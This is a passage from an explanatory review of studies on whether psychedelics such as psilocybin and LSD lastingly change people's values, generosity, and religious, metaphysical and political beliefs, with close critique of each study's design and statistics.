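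| 6 months after a festival (Yudkin and colleagues) | Gave tickets to a stranger | More from people who felt transformed; no earlier score, no test of psychedelics | A smaller chance of a $50 voucher |
| Up to a year after a psilocybin retreat (Åkesson and colleagues) | Rated how connected they felt | Higher than before; no control group | None |
| 68 or 94 weeks after LSD (Holze and colleagues) | Rated how much more altruistic they had become | Over 47% of the maximum; no control group | None |

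None of these studies shows that a psychedelic changed how much people would give up for strangers over a period of months. Only one result shows a psychedelic leading people to give up money for someone else, and it was measured on the day they took the drug. The closest to outside evidence over a longer period comes from friends and relatives of the Hopkins volunteers, who rated them slightly higher two months after psilocybin. In the King's trial, scores for empathy and willingness to share did not differ from those on placebo.

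Researchers have hardly looked for a change in prosocial behaviour, so the absence of evidence for one is only weak evidence against it. Detecting one would take a large trial. If psilocybin increased donations by 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A game whose results vary widely from month to month would make a real change harder to detect, so it would help to have each person make many choices, with amounts of money they would miss.

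*Investigating the effects of serotonin stimulation on social behavior in healthy individuals* describes a trial whose design comes closer. Healthy volunteers take MDMA, psilocybin or methylphenidate, which serves as an active placebo, and do the same social behaviour tasks before the drug and four weeks later. The tasks include a computer game about helping others and a short trust game for real money. The most anyone can win in the trust game is one Swiss franc, however, so even a clear result would not show what people do when kindness costs them more.

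## Religious, metaphysical and political beliefs

Someone who comes to believe in God, or to think that trees have minds, may start to live differently even if their values stay the same. Psychedelics could change beliefs in two ways. They might push people toward particular convictions, such as belief in a spiritual world, wherever people take them. Or they might strengthen whatever beliefs the surroundings and company supply, so that a divinity student comes to believe in God and a party activist becomes angrier at the opposing party. People in very different settings should change in the same direction if the first explanation is right, and in different directions if the second is.

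### Psilocybin in a chapel

The best-known experiment on psychedelics and religion took place in a Boston University chapel on Good Friday 1962. Walter Pahnke, a graduate student who worked with the psychologist Timothy Leary at Harvard, gave capsules to 20 volunteers, most of them Protestant divinity students. They sat in the chapel's basement and, as *Secular Mysticism* describes, listened to a sermon relayed from the main chapel above. Ten had taken psilocybin, and the other ten had taken nicotinic acid, a B vitamin that makes the skin flush, as an active placebo.

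The flush came on before the psilocybin took effect, so some of the controls thought at first that they had received the drug. The flush faded, though, and the students could tell who had taken what well before the service ended. Eight of the ten students on psilocybin reported powerful mystical experiences, compared with one of the controls (Pollan, 2025, *This is Your Priest on Drugs*). A gap that wide would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The experiment is decent evidence that psilocybin makes a mystical experience more likely among religious people at a religious service. But it didn't test psilocybin in any other setting, so we can't tell how much of the experiences' religious content came from the drug rather than the chapel service.

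Pahnke's definition of a mystical experience also complicates research on lasting change. *Implications of LSD and Experimental Mysticism* (Pahnke and Richards, 1966) lists nine features, including unity and a sense of sacredness. The ninth is a positive change in attitudes or behaviour, such as more tolerance, more compassion and a stronger commitment to one's vocation. If improvement is one of the criteria, people who have mystical experiences improve by definition. Pahnke and Richards did say that much more research was needed on how long such changes last and how far they show in everyday life.

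About 25 years later, Rick Doblin, who had founded an organisation that campaigns for psychedelic medicine, questioned seven of the ten participants who had taken psilocybin and nine of the controls. He published the results in 1991. All seven in the psilocybin group still thought their experience had been genuinely mystical and had contributed something unique to their spiritual lives, while none of the controls did. The psilocybin group also reported greater tolerance of other religions, deeper commitment to their work and more appreciation of life and nature.

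The men's conviction lasted a quarter of a century, which is impressive, but they were judging their own change and had known for decades which group they were in. Many had also spent those decades in or around churches, where people would have valued a story of meeting God. Three of the ten were missing, which matters in so small a group because not everyone's experience was good. Pollan writes that one participant fled the chapel, possibly to preach to passers-by, and had to be restrained and injected with an antipsychotic. Pahnke left this out of his published account.

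### Psilocybin for ministers and rabbis

Some fifty years later, researchers at Johns Hopkins and New York University ran a trial of psilocybin with 29 clergy who had never taken a psychedelic (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*). They randomly assigned 13 to start immediately and 16 to wait. Each participant was offered two sessions about a month apart, with a dose of 20 mg per 70 kg of body weight in the first and 20 or 30 mg per 70 kg in the second.

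Six months after screening, when only the first group had taken psilocybin, its members reported significantly more positive change than the other group in their religious practice, attitudes to their religion and effectiveness as religious leaders. Twenty-four people completed both sessions. Sixteen months after the second, 96% of them rated at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 79% strongly agreed that the sessions had improved religious practices such as prayer and their daily sense of the sacred.

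A waiting list controls for the passage of time but not for expectation, because the people still waiting knew they had taken nothing and had no remarkable event to credit with a change. The control students in McGlothlin's trial were in a similar position. The long-term percentages also leave out the five people who did not come back for a second session. One of them was Rita Powell, now the Episcopal chaplain at Harvard, who told an audience there that her first session had brought her to a place without form, fear or joy. If all five had reported no benefit to their religious practice, the 79% would have fallen to 66%, which is still a majority.

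The bigger problem is that the researchers seem to have told participants what kind of experience to have. They advertised for clergy to take part in research on "psilocybin and sacred experience", and later questionnaires asked participants about their "sacred experience". Hunt Priest, an Episcopal minister, took his capsule from an incense burner shaped like a chalice. He told Pollan that he no longer remembered his guide's exact words, but had understood from them that he was about to meet God. The statistician Andrew Gelman told Pollan that if researchers tell people they will have a sacred experience, some of them will.

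The volunteers were probably receptive too. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that many had been considering leaving the profession and so may have been looking for a way back to the divine. Some would presumably have recovered their enthusiasm anyway. The sample was also 97% white, 76% Christian and 69% male, and included only one Muslim.

There were also problems with how the Hopkins team ran the study. After complaints, including one from co-author Matthew Johnson, the university's ethics board audited the Hopkins site and found what it called "serious non-compliance". Two people had worked on the research without approval, and one of them was also a funder. A third, who led the analysis of the interviews, had approval, but the board had not known that this person was also a funder. The researchers had not properly disclosed or managed these conflicts of interest, and had not told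 the board who was paying for the study. The board required them to state all this in any publication, and they did.

The senior author, Stephen Ross, accepted the criticism and told Pollan that a donor should not be conducting research. T. Cody Swift, a funder who had interviewed participants, said he hadn't known that the board was unaware of his dual role, and that the team had always planned to disclose it in the paper. Fifteen participants signed an open letter disagreeing with a pastor who had publicly criticised the study. One co-author, Robert Jesse, helped design the study and also advises a fund that paid for it. That fund grew out of a charity devoted to making direct experience of the sacred more widely available. None of this suggests that anyone altered data, but when most of the evidence is self-reported, the hopes of the people asking the questions can affect the answers.

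### Deeper faith, or a different one

The clergy's religious lives changed in different ways. Pollan, who has donated to psychedelic research at Hopkins, interviewed several of them. An Eastern Orthodox priest who had dreaded the liturgy now found it meaningful. Sughra Ahmed, the Muslim participant, felt closer to God than ever but drifted away from prayers and rituals. A Congregationalist minister experienced turning into an Aztec god and then into Shiva. A rabbi concluded that all the truths are in all the religions, and a Presbyterian minister had less patience with institutional religion.

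These stories count against the idea that psilocybin only strengthens whatever someone already believes. People seem to move in a common direction, away from the authority of one tradition and toward a God whom anyone can meet directly. But Richards, one of the guides at Hopkins, already had a similar outlook. He and Pahnke had argued in 1966 that mystics of all faiths share one core experience. A Zen teacher in the study, whose tradition puts less emphasis on meeting God, described her session as "not life-altering".

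In the King's trial, by contrast, volunteers took psilocybin without any religious framing. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues used the Life Changes Inventory, which rates changes from −2 to +2, and found that at the last follow-up religiousness had changed by −0.04 on 10 mg, 0.00 on 25 mg and 0.03 on placebo. The confidence interval for the higher dose rules out an average rise of more than about a quarter of a point over placebo. The psilocybin groups were willing to report other changes, and gave much higher ratings than the placebo group for their quest for meaning (0.51 and 0.47, compared with 0.12).

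Clergy and ordinary volunteers differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of setting. Still, the results suggest that psychedelics don't make people religious wherever they take them. "Religious" may also be the wrong word for what changes. In *Navigating groundlessness*, an interview study of 26 people who had struggled after a psychedelic experience, eight had moved from atheism and materialism to a spiritual outlook. Another four had lost faith in the God of a traditional religion and adopted more mystical or magical beliefs, including one who had considered becoming a rabbi and became a pagan. A question about religiousness might miss these people's changes, or count them as less religious than before.

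### Away from materialism

Metaphysical beliefs are beliefs about what fundamentally exists. Materialists, or physicalists, think that everything is physical and that the brain fully explains the mind. Dualists think that mind and matter are separate, idealists think that matter derives from mind, and panpsychists think that mind is present in all things, including rocks. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) asked people about to attend a psychedelic ceremony or other guided session how much they agreed with 13 metaphysical statements. Answers to nine statements correlated closely enough that the researchers combined them into a single score for non-physicalist belief.

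| Change in non-physicalist belief (standard deviations) | 4 weeks after | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone followed up (122 people) | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| First-time users (53 people) | 0.53 | 0.73 |

These shifts are larger than the gain in nature-relatedness in Kettner's earlier survey, and they did not fade. But the results come from one in seven of the 866 people who answered the belief questions at the start, and there was no comparison group. People who book an ayahuasca retreat may already be losing confidence in materialism, and might have continued to lose it without the retreat.

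Timmermann and colleagues also grouped people by the position they had endorsed most strongly beforehand. Most of the committed materialists moved away from materialism, but 37% of the committed dualists also moved to a mixed view or none. Regression to the mean would produce some of this movement, but only the materialists moved significantly more often than they stayed, so respondents probably did shift somewhat away from materialism.

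The best evidence that the drug matters comes from the trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram for depression, in which patients responded to five of the same statements. Non-physicalist belief rose by 0.45 standard deviations after six weeks in the 30 patients given full doses of psilocybin, and did not change significantly in the 29 given escitalopram. Both groups had the same psychological support and knew they would receive some psilocybin, so the setting alone can't explain a difference between them. However, Timmermann and colleagues used a one-tailed test for that difference (p = 0.041). On a two-tailed test p would be about 0.08, so they are too generous in saying the results "replicated well".

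Even a real difference between the groups would not show that the drug itself determined how beliefs changed. A full dose might make patients more open to new beliefs, and the beliefs themselves might come from the therapists or from what patients had read about psychedelics. Timmermann and colleagues did not record what the staff or the other people at the ceremonies thought about consciousness, which they call an oversight. In the ceremonies, beliefs shifted more in people who had felt emotionally in tune with the rest of the group, and the strength of that link depended on how much they usually conformed to their peers. Fatalism, the belief that fate determines what happens, rose at four weeks but had returned to its earlier level by six months in the group as a whole. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that psychedelic culture keeps reinforcing belief in other realms but includes little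 about fate.

Researchers could separate the drug's effect from that of its surroundings by randomly assigning people to a full or a very low dose, and to preparation by either a convinced materialist or a convinced panpsychist. If psilocybin pushes people away from materialism, the full dose should do so with both guides. If it strengthens the guide's message, the two full-dose groups should diverge, each toward its guide's view.

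Other studies disagree about whether metaphysical beliefs change much. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a commentary, describes two studies by Nayak and colleagues. In one, people credited a single psychedelic experience with a range of new non-physicalist beliefs. The other followed people over time and found little or no change. The same gap between reported and measured change has appeared with altruism, empathy and personality. But Timmermann's survey measured beliefs before and after, so faulty recall can't explain its result.

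*Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* (2024) links past psychedelic use to wellbeing through belief in idealism. It also cites an earlier finding by Lerner and Lyvers that recreational users were more likely to believe in a universal soul and the unity of all things. Both findings concern people who had already taken psychedelics, so people drawn to such ideas may simply have been more likely to try the drugs.

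The questionnaires are also less precise than the philosophy. Sjöstedt-Hughes, in the paper to which the commentary responds, points out that panpsychism comes in physicalist as well as idealist and dualist versions. Someone who decides that electrons have some rudimentary experience, and that this is a physical fact about them, has not given up physicalism, but she would count as having moved away from it on Timmermann's score.

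### New beliefs, old values

A change in belief can alter what someone cares about without changing their underlying values. Suppose Ruth thinks that suffering matters wherever it occurs, and would rate its importance at 10. She thinks there is a 1% chance that a tree can suffer, so harm to a tree weighs 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, in her decisions. At a retreat, she starts to take seriously the idea that plants are conscious, and her estimate rises to 30%. Harm to a tree now weighs 3, thirty times as much as before, and she may join a campaign against logging. She would still rate the importance of suffering at 10.

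One could find out whether Ruth's values had changed by changing her belief back. If a botanist persuaded her that trees feel nothing and she lost interest in the campaign, her concern had depended on the belief. If she still wanted to save the wood, she would have come to care about trees for some other reason. Questionnaires on nature or altruism don't include such a test, and they would show the same rise in Ruth's concern for trees in both cases.

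A change in beliefs about death can also change how someone pursues money and status. A man who believes that death is the end may work seventy hours a week to leave a name behind him. If he comes to think that his mind will outlive his body, he no longer needs to leave a name. His friends will say that he has stopped caring about success, but he might say that he still wants not to disappear, as he always did.

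Some of the changes people describe after psychedelics could therefore come from ordinary reasoning from new premises. If so, it matters more whether those premises are true. A vivid experience of a conscious universe is weak evidence that the universe is conscious, because the drug could produce that experience either way. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that people who run trials and retreats may have a duty to warn participants that their beliefs could change. They measured beliefs and wellbeing but not values, so their data can't show whether the people who became panpsychists also came to care about different things.

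### Liberal and authoritarian views

Psychedelics have had a reputation for making people left-wing since the 1960s. *Psychedelics, Personality and Political Perspectives* (2017), a survey of 893 people by Nour, Evans and Carhart-Harris, found that those who had used psychedelics more held less authoritarian views. People with the most intense past experiences of ego-dissolution were also more liberal. Cocaine use showed no such pattern, so a dislike of authority among people who break drug laws doesn't fully explain the link. But liberal people may be more willing to try psychedelics, and more willing to let go once they have. Nour warned PsyPost, a psychology news site, against reading the study as showing what the drugs do to people.

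In an earlier study, authoritarian views fell in seven depressed patients given psilocybin. Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in three larger groups in *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*. One of them had also worked on the earlier study. Participants rated the same five statements, such as that schools should teach children to obey authority, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

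| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took a psychedelic by choice | 269 | 1.87 | 1.79 (2 weeks) |
| Healthy volunteers, 25 mg psilocybin | 28 | 2.09 | 1.96 (4 weeks) |
| Depressed patients, psilocybin | 30 | 2.24 | 2.21 (6 weeks) |
| Depressed patients, escitalopram | 29 | 2.18 | 2.12 (6 weeks) |

Scores fell slightly in every group, but none of the changes was significant, and the fall was no larger on psilocybin than on escitalopram. Judging by the spread of the patients' scores, psilocybin's true effect relative to escitalopram is probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.2. An effect as large as the 0.46-point fall in the seven patients after a week therefore looks unlikely, at least six weeks into treatment, but a fall of 0.1 points remains possible.

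Simonsson and colleagues note that their participants started with lower scores than the seven patients, so their scores had less room to fall. The statements are also not ideal for these samples. For example, someone planning to take an illegal drug has probably already rejected the statement that people should always obey the law, even a wrong one. The 59 patients whose metaphysical beliefs Timmermann and colleagues measured are more informative here. They seem to have become somewhat less materialist after psilocybin, but no less authoritarian.

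Johnson, the Hopkins researcher who complained about the clergy study, had earlier argued in an article that *There's No Good Evidence That Psychedelics Can Change Your Politics or Religion*. That still seems right for politics, if it means a change in one predictable direction. Pace and Devenot (2021) add in *Right-Wing Psychedelia* that plenty of people have stayed authoritarian after taking psychedelics, or became radicalised after using them heavily. They think the dramatic conversions people report depend on context. Individual cases can't show what the drugs contributed, but they rule out the claim that psychedelics reliably make people liberal.

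### The Fourth of July and the party conventions

If psychedelics amplify the political mood around the user, the date of use might matter. A 2026 study in *Psychedelic Medicine* followed American adults for two months and asked about their support for partisan violence, meaning harm to political opponents. *Tripping during a political convention was linked to more support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that support fell among people whose most intense psychedelic experience came on the Fourth of July, compared with people who had taken psychedelics on other dates. Exploratory analyses found the opposite pattern for the party conventions. These were the 2024 conventions, according to DB Recovery Resources' *Psychedelics shift political attitudes*, and support was also higher after experiences close to Election Day.

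Only a small part of this large study bears on timing. Healing Maps' *Can Psychedelics Shift Political Beliefs?* reports 21,990 people at the start and 12,345 at the follow-up, of whom 505 had used psychedelics in between. If their most intense experiences had been spread evenly over 60 days, only about eight would have fallen on any one day. The holiday no doubt drew more, but even with 25 people, a comparison with the other users could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation in how much scores changed. Few people openly support violence against opponents, so two or three extreme answers could also move the average of a group this size.

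The events can't easily explain the pattern, because people who took psychedelics on other days lived through the same holiday and conventions. But participants weren't assigned dates, and someone who takes mushrooms with friends on the Fourth of July may differ from someone who takes them alone during a convention speech. Angry partisans may also have been getting angrier that summer with or without a drug. The time between the experience and the second questionnaire would also vary with the date, so one group's answers may reflect more of the afterglow than another's.

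There were also several political dates to choose from, and the more dates researchers try, the more likely it is that one will show a difference by chance. The convention result should therefore be treated as a hypothesis to test at the next election. A simple check would be to ask people who take no psychedelics what they did on the same days. If spending the Fourth of July sober with friends is also associated with less support for violence, the holiday or the company may explain the lower support.

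## Personal values measured directly: two studies from 2026

Most research so far has measured things close to values, such as openness, feeling part of nature or believing in other realms. In the 1960s, McGlothlin's students rated different ways of living before and after LSD, but few researchers since have asked people who take psychedelics such direct questions. Two studies published in 2026 did. The King's College London trial had a placebo group, but asked people only afterwards how much their values had changed. A Swiss-led online survey asked people before and after the drug how important twelve parts of life were to them, but had no control group.

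### How the King's trial worked

Rucker and colleagues ran the trial in 2018 and 2019, mainly to test whether therapists could safely give psilocybin to several people at once. They recruited through online advertisements and word of mouth. Of the 89 volunteers, 86 had a degree or a higher diploma, and 33 had taken psilocybin before, though not in the previous year. The volunteers' openness scores averaged 34.4, compared with a population norm of 26.5. Many were probably already interested in psychedelics, unlike the students McGlothlin recruited.

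The volunteers met the therapists as a group the day before dosing. On the dosing day, up to six people at a time took five identical capsules each in the same room. Each person had a curtained bed, a therapist, eyeshades and earphones. The researchers randomised each person's dose separately, so the same session could include people on 25 mg and people on a starch placebo.

Some of the placebo group probably realised what they had taken and felt let down, though the researchers never asked the volunteers to guess. On the day of the session, positive mood fell by about five points on a standard scale in the placebo group but did not fall in the psilocybin groups. All four people who did not complete the study had taken placebo.

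### Reported change on the Life Changes Inventory

Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues measured values with the Life Changes Inventory. Kenneth Ring devised the original version, and *The Life Changes Inventory Revised* (Greyson and Ring, 2004) describes its history and presents an updated version. The King's volunteers rated each item from −2 to +2 both 8 and 85 days after taking the capsules.

The table gives the averages at day 85. A person would score 0.66, the average for concern for others, by marking a one-step increase on about two-thirds of the items and no change on the rest.

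| Area | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg | 25 mg minus placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 items | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.37 (0.19 to 0.55) |
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.52 (0.24 to 0.80) |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| Spirituality | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.37 (0.09 to 0.65) |
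| Quest for meaning | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.63) |
| Appreciation of death | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.22 (−0.01 to 0.45) |
| Social and planetary values | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 (−0.06 to 0.32) |
| Religiousness | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.24) |
| Worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) |

Across both doses and both follow-ups, the researchers made 40 comparisons with placebo. Of these, 26 were significant, far more than the two or so expected by chance. The two doses did not differ significantly from each other on any measure.

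The results only partly fit a shift toward self-transcendence on Schwartz's circle. Concern for others, which is close to his benevolence, rose. Social and planetary concern, which is closer to universalism, was slightly higher on 25 mg than on placebo at day 8, but not at day 85. Such a shift should also make worldly achievement less important. This happened on 10 mg (0.25 lower than placebo), but the fall on 25 mg was smaller and not significant. The largest changes were in appreciation of life and self-acceptance, which describe how people feel about their lives and themselves more than what they prioritize.

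The volunteers reported no change in religiousness and a decrease in worldly achievement, so they weren't just marking everything as increased. But people give similar answers after experiences that don't require a drug. In *Unitive/mystical experiences and life changes*, Schneeberger (2010) surveyed 160 adults who said they had had a mystical experience, which she describes as generally spontaneous. They reported increases in the same five areas as the King's volunteers, as well as in social and planetary concern. They also reported a decrease in worldly achievement and no change in religiousness.

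Feelings of unity may change people in much the same way whatever causes them. Alternatively, people may share an idea of how a profound experience should change someone, and answer the survey accordingly. Schneeberger surveyed people only once, so her data fit both explanations.

*Near-death experiences after cardiac arrest* compared patients who remembered a near-death experience with patients who didn't. Two years after doctors revived them, those who remembered one reported more change on a life-change inventory, for example in their social attitudes and interest in the meaning of life. Nearly dying can't by itself explain the difference, because both groups had nearly died. But only the patients who remembered a near-death experience had a remarkable experience to which they could credit a change.

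Like McGlothlin's control students, the placebo group at King's had no such experience. The inventory's questions were about changes since the psilocybin experience, so volunteers who knew they had taken starch may have left out changes that had other causes.

### Inflated reports, or questionnaires that miss the change

The before-and-after measures, by contrast, showed no significant differences from placebo. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues compared the groups on five personality traits and nine kinds of psychiatric symptom, and Rucker and colleagues on eight scores for empathy, social responsibility and sharing. Across the 88 comparisons in the two studies, chance alone would produce about four significant results.

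One explanation is that the volunteers overstated how much they had changed. The clearest hint comes from the 10 mg group, who reported more self-acceptance at day 85 (an average of 0.61) even though their neuroticism scores had risen by about two points since before the drug. Neuroticism scores partly reflect feeling inferior, worthless or ashamed. They rose nearly as much on placebo, so psilocybin probably wasn't the cause. But if the 10 mg group really had come to accept themselves more, they would be expected to score lower on neuroticism than the placebo group, and they didn't.

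Patients recovering from serious illness also report changes that their scores don't confirm. *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes* followed people who had a stem-cell transplant. The growth they reported afterwards correlated only weakly (0.25) with the change in their scores. The correlation was highest for personal strengths (0.29) and appreciation of life (0.25), and lower for relations with other people (0.17, not significant) and spirituality (−0.01). *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, a study of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, sums up earlier research in the same way. If psychedelics are similar, the reports of greater concern for others and greater spirituality, which matter most here, are among the least reliable.

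Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues suspect that volunteers' beliefs about psilocybin shaped their answers, especially among those who had taken it before. Their data don't support a stronger effect in previous users, because earlier use had almost no correlation with overall reported change in the psilocybin groups (0.06 at day 8 and −0.08 at day 85). This is only weak evidence about expectation in general, since someone who has only read about psilocybin can also expect a great deal from it.

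The other explanation is that the volunteers' values did change and the questionnaires missed it. None of the before-and-after measures was a values questionnaire. Two of the social responsibility scores, for instance, measure fulfilling expectations and complying with social rules. On Schwartz's circle those are closer to conformity than to benevolence, and someone who has come to care more about strangers would not necessarily become more obedient. The empathy questionnaire measures how a person usually responds to other people's feelings, which is a trait rather than a value. No questionnaire given before the drug measured how much spirituality or a sense of purpose mattered to the volunteers.

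With so few participants, the questionnaires were also too imprecise to rule out moderate changes. The published intervals can be roughly converted to standard deviations. On 25 mg, reported concern for others was about one standard deviation higher than on placebo at day 85, and could have been as little as 0.5 higher. Measured empathy was about 0.2 higher, but the true difference could be between −0.3 and 0.8. A true difference of 0.6, for example, would fit both results.

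The agreeableness scores make a change that large less likely. Agreeableness was about 0.2 standard deviations lower on 25 mg than on placebo, and the interval rules out a rise of much more than 0.3.

The sharing task is the most interesting of the null results. Like the task in Dolder's study of LSD, it scores generosity as an angle, which is smaller for people who keep more for themselves. By day 85 the angle had fallen by 3.3 degrees in the placebo group and 0.9 degrees in the 25 mg group, and had not changed in the 10 mg group. The difference from placebo was 3.4 degrees on 10 mg (interval −0.2 to 7.0) and 2.4 degrees on 25 mg (−1.2 to 6.1). Combining the two doses gives a difference of about 2.9 degrees and a t of about 1.8, just short of significance on a two-tailed test.

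This result comes closer to evidence of a lasting prosocial effect than "no difference" suggests. But people on psilocybin didn't become more generous than before. The groups differed because the placebo group became less generous, which might well reflect disappointment at not getting the drug.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The volunteers seem to have overstated their change, because a change of a full standard deviation would probably have shown up to some degree on the other measures. They could still have changed by 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, which this trial would usually have missed. Asking friends or relatives to rate the volunteers, as the Hopkins researchers did, would have helped.

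### Oceanic boundlessness and reported change

Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues also asked which aspect of the psilocybin session led people to report change. Their main candidate was oceanic boundlessness, a questionnaire score for blissful feelings of unity and a loosened sense of the boundaries of the self. Volunteers answered the questions five or six hours after taking the capsules. *Predicting the Intensity of Psychedelic-Induced Mystical and Challenging Experience* cites a correlation of 0.93 between this score and a standard questionnaire on mystical experience, so the two measure nearly the same thing.

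The researchers used mediation analysis, which splits a drug's effect into a part that could run through the experience and a part that doesn't. They first estimated how much psilocybin raised oceanic boundlessness, then how much reported change increased with each extra point of oceanic boundlessness among people in the same group. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, and the rest of the drug's effect is the direct effect.

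At day 85, oceanic boundlessness accounted for about 40% of the effect of 10 mg and about half the effect of 25 mg. At day 8 it accounted for more, roughly half and two thirds. The day 85 indirect effects, through oceanic boundlessness, were 0.20 for 10 mg and 0.24 for 25 mg, and the direct effects were 0.31 and 0.23. These add up to more than the differences in the table above, perhaps because the researchers rescaled the ratings for this analysis, so the proportions are more useful than the effect sizes.

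The link also weakened over time. In the psilocybin groups, oceanic boundlessness correlated with overall reported change at 0.51 on day 8 and 0.31 on day 85. For concern for others, the researchers found full mediation at day 8 and none at day 85. Full mediation means only that the direct effect was no longer significant, which can easily happen in a small trial even when a fair amount of that effect remains.

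The trial randomized who took psilocybin, so it shows that the drug raised oceanic boundlessness. But none of this shows that feelings of unity caused people to report change, because nobody randomly assigned volunteers to a more or less blissful session. The second step of the analysis therefore has the same weakness as the Hopkins result on mystical-type experience and openness.

Suppose that everyone who realises they have taken psilocybin reports some change because they expect it, whatever happens in the session. Half of them tend to give strong answers and half tend to give cautious ones. The first group scores 70 for oceanic boundlessness and 0.5 for change, and the second scores 40 and 0.4. On placebo, everyone scores 5 and 0.1.

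In this example, psilocybin raises oceanic boundlessness by 50 points on average and reported change by 0.35. Within the psilocybin group, a 30-point difference in oceanic boundlessness corresponds to a 0.1 difference in reported change, so a 50-point difference would correspond to about 0.17. A mediation analysis would therefore attribute nearly half of psilocybin's effect on reported change to oceanic boundlessness, even though the experience had no influence on what people reported.

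The experience did come first, which rules out reported change having caused it, but doesn't deal with anything that influenced both.

Comparing the doses might have helped if the higher one had produced a much stronger experience, but oceanic boundlessness was 49 points above placebo on 10 mg and 55 on 25 mg. If the mediation analysis is right, those six or seven extra points would add only about 0.03 to reported change, far too little to detect. The two groups would also report similar change if expectation were the cause, since most people in both could tell they had taken psilocybin. Reported change did rise with the dose in the Hopkins dose trial, but each volunteer there took every dose and could compare them, whereas the King's volunteers took only one.

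The researchers found one other mediator, but it looks more like a chance result than a real effect. Changes in hearing during the session fully mediated the rise in social and planetary concern at day 8, and the researchers suggest that people may find what they hear on psilocybin meaningful. However, they calculated 160 correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and about eight would be significant by chance. The results for oceanic boundlessness are much too consistent to be due to chance, with 15 of its 20 correlations significant.

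As planned, they also tested cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt when the rules change. The three groups made about the same number of errors on the task at day 8, but the volunteers had not been tested on it before the drug.

### Twelve values before and after

*Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA* (Calder, Diehl and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who planned to take one of these drugs within three months. Before taking the drug, and again one week and four weeks after, participants rated how important each of twelve parts of life was to them, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Ten came from an existing questionnaire and included family, friendship, work, spirituality and community life. The researchers added environmental issues and art.

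The advertisements said only that the study was about how psychedelics affect people, and nobody told participants beforehand that it would ask about values. That makes it less likely that people signed up because they had something to say about their values. All participants had used a psychedelic or MDMA before, a median of 12 times. Of the 74 who answered after a week, about a third had taken psilocybin mushrooms, about a fifth had taken LSD, and 14 had taken MDMA. Fifty-eight people completed the whole study.

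After one week, people rated spirituality 1.04 points higher than before, family 0.80, community life 0.68 and intimate relationships 0.57. The family item excluded partners and children, who had their own items. Only family was still significantly higher at four weeks, by 0.57 points. Ratings of the importance of environmental issues, art and work did not change significantly.

The gains in the other three values could have shrunk without disappearing, because with 58 people left, the study could only just detect a rise of about half a point. The evidence for family is also modest, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.0.

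For all twelve values, people who gave a low rating at the start were more likely to give a higher one a week later. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if psychedelics did not help people who had lost touch with what matters to them. For example, 100 people might always value family at 7, but on any given day half of them happen to answer 6 and the other half 8. Although their values haven't changed, those who first answered 6 will average 7 the next time, a gain of one point, and those who first answered 8 will drop by one point on average.

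In that example the average stays at 7, so regression to the mean doesn't by itself explain why the average score for family rose in the whole group. It could do so only if people tended to join the survey at a low point. If answers swing by one point either way, nine in ten people would have had to start on a low day to produce a rise of 0.8, or seven in ten if answers swing by two points. Those shares seem rather high, but regression to the mean could easily explain part of the rise. The season, a family visit or answering the same questions again could also have contributed.

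The survey had no control group, but the MDMA users are a rough substitute because they too had planned a drug experience and viewed it favourably. Spirituality rose 2.19 points more in people who took a psychedelic than in people who took MDMA, after adjustment for several factors, including whether they had sought a spiritual experience. At face value, spirituality rose by about 1.5 points on psychedelics and fell by about 0.7 on MDMA. This is the survey's best evidence that the choice of drug matters, although it depends on 14 MDMA users who chose the drug themselves. Calder and colleagues found no significant difference between the drugs for family and community life.

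The researchers had expected experienced users to change less than newer users, but the number of earlier experiences made no significant difference. That is hard to reconcile with permanent change. If each experience permanently raised the importance of family by 0.57 points, 12 experiences would raise it by nearly seven points on a scale from 1 to 10. Either most of the gain wears off each time or later experiences add much less, and the survey found no sign that they do.

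### Comparing the two designs

The table sets the results side by side. The scales differ, so only the direction and duration of the changes are comparable.

| Area | King's trial, day 85: reported change on 25 mg minus placebo | Survey, one week: change in importance | Survey, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | Concern for others +0.51 | Family +0.80, community life +0.68, intimate relationships +0.57 | Only family significantly higher (+0.57) |
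| Spirituality | +0.37 | +1.04 | Not significantly higher |
| Environment | Social and planetary values +0.13, not significant | No significant change | No significant change |
| Success and work | Worldly achievement −0.10, not significant | Work: no significant change | No significant change |

The survey makes it harder to dismiss everything the King's volunteers said as faulty memory, because people who didn't have to remember or judge any change also rated relationships and spirituality as more important a week after the drug. The two studies differ on how long the changes last. In the King's trial, overall reported change on 25 mg was 0.42 at day 8 and 0.47 at day 85. In the survey, most of the gains were no longer detectable after four weeks. The survey's participants had much more experience with psychedelics, and perhaps the effect lasts longer in people who are newer to them. But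 the inventory may also be poor at picking up a change that wears off. A man who decided in the first week that psilocybin had made him more spiritual can go on saying so three months later, even if he now cares about spirituality no more than before. A fresh rating from 1 to 10 would be more likely to reveal that.
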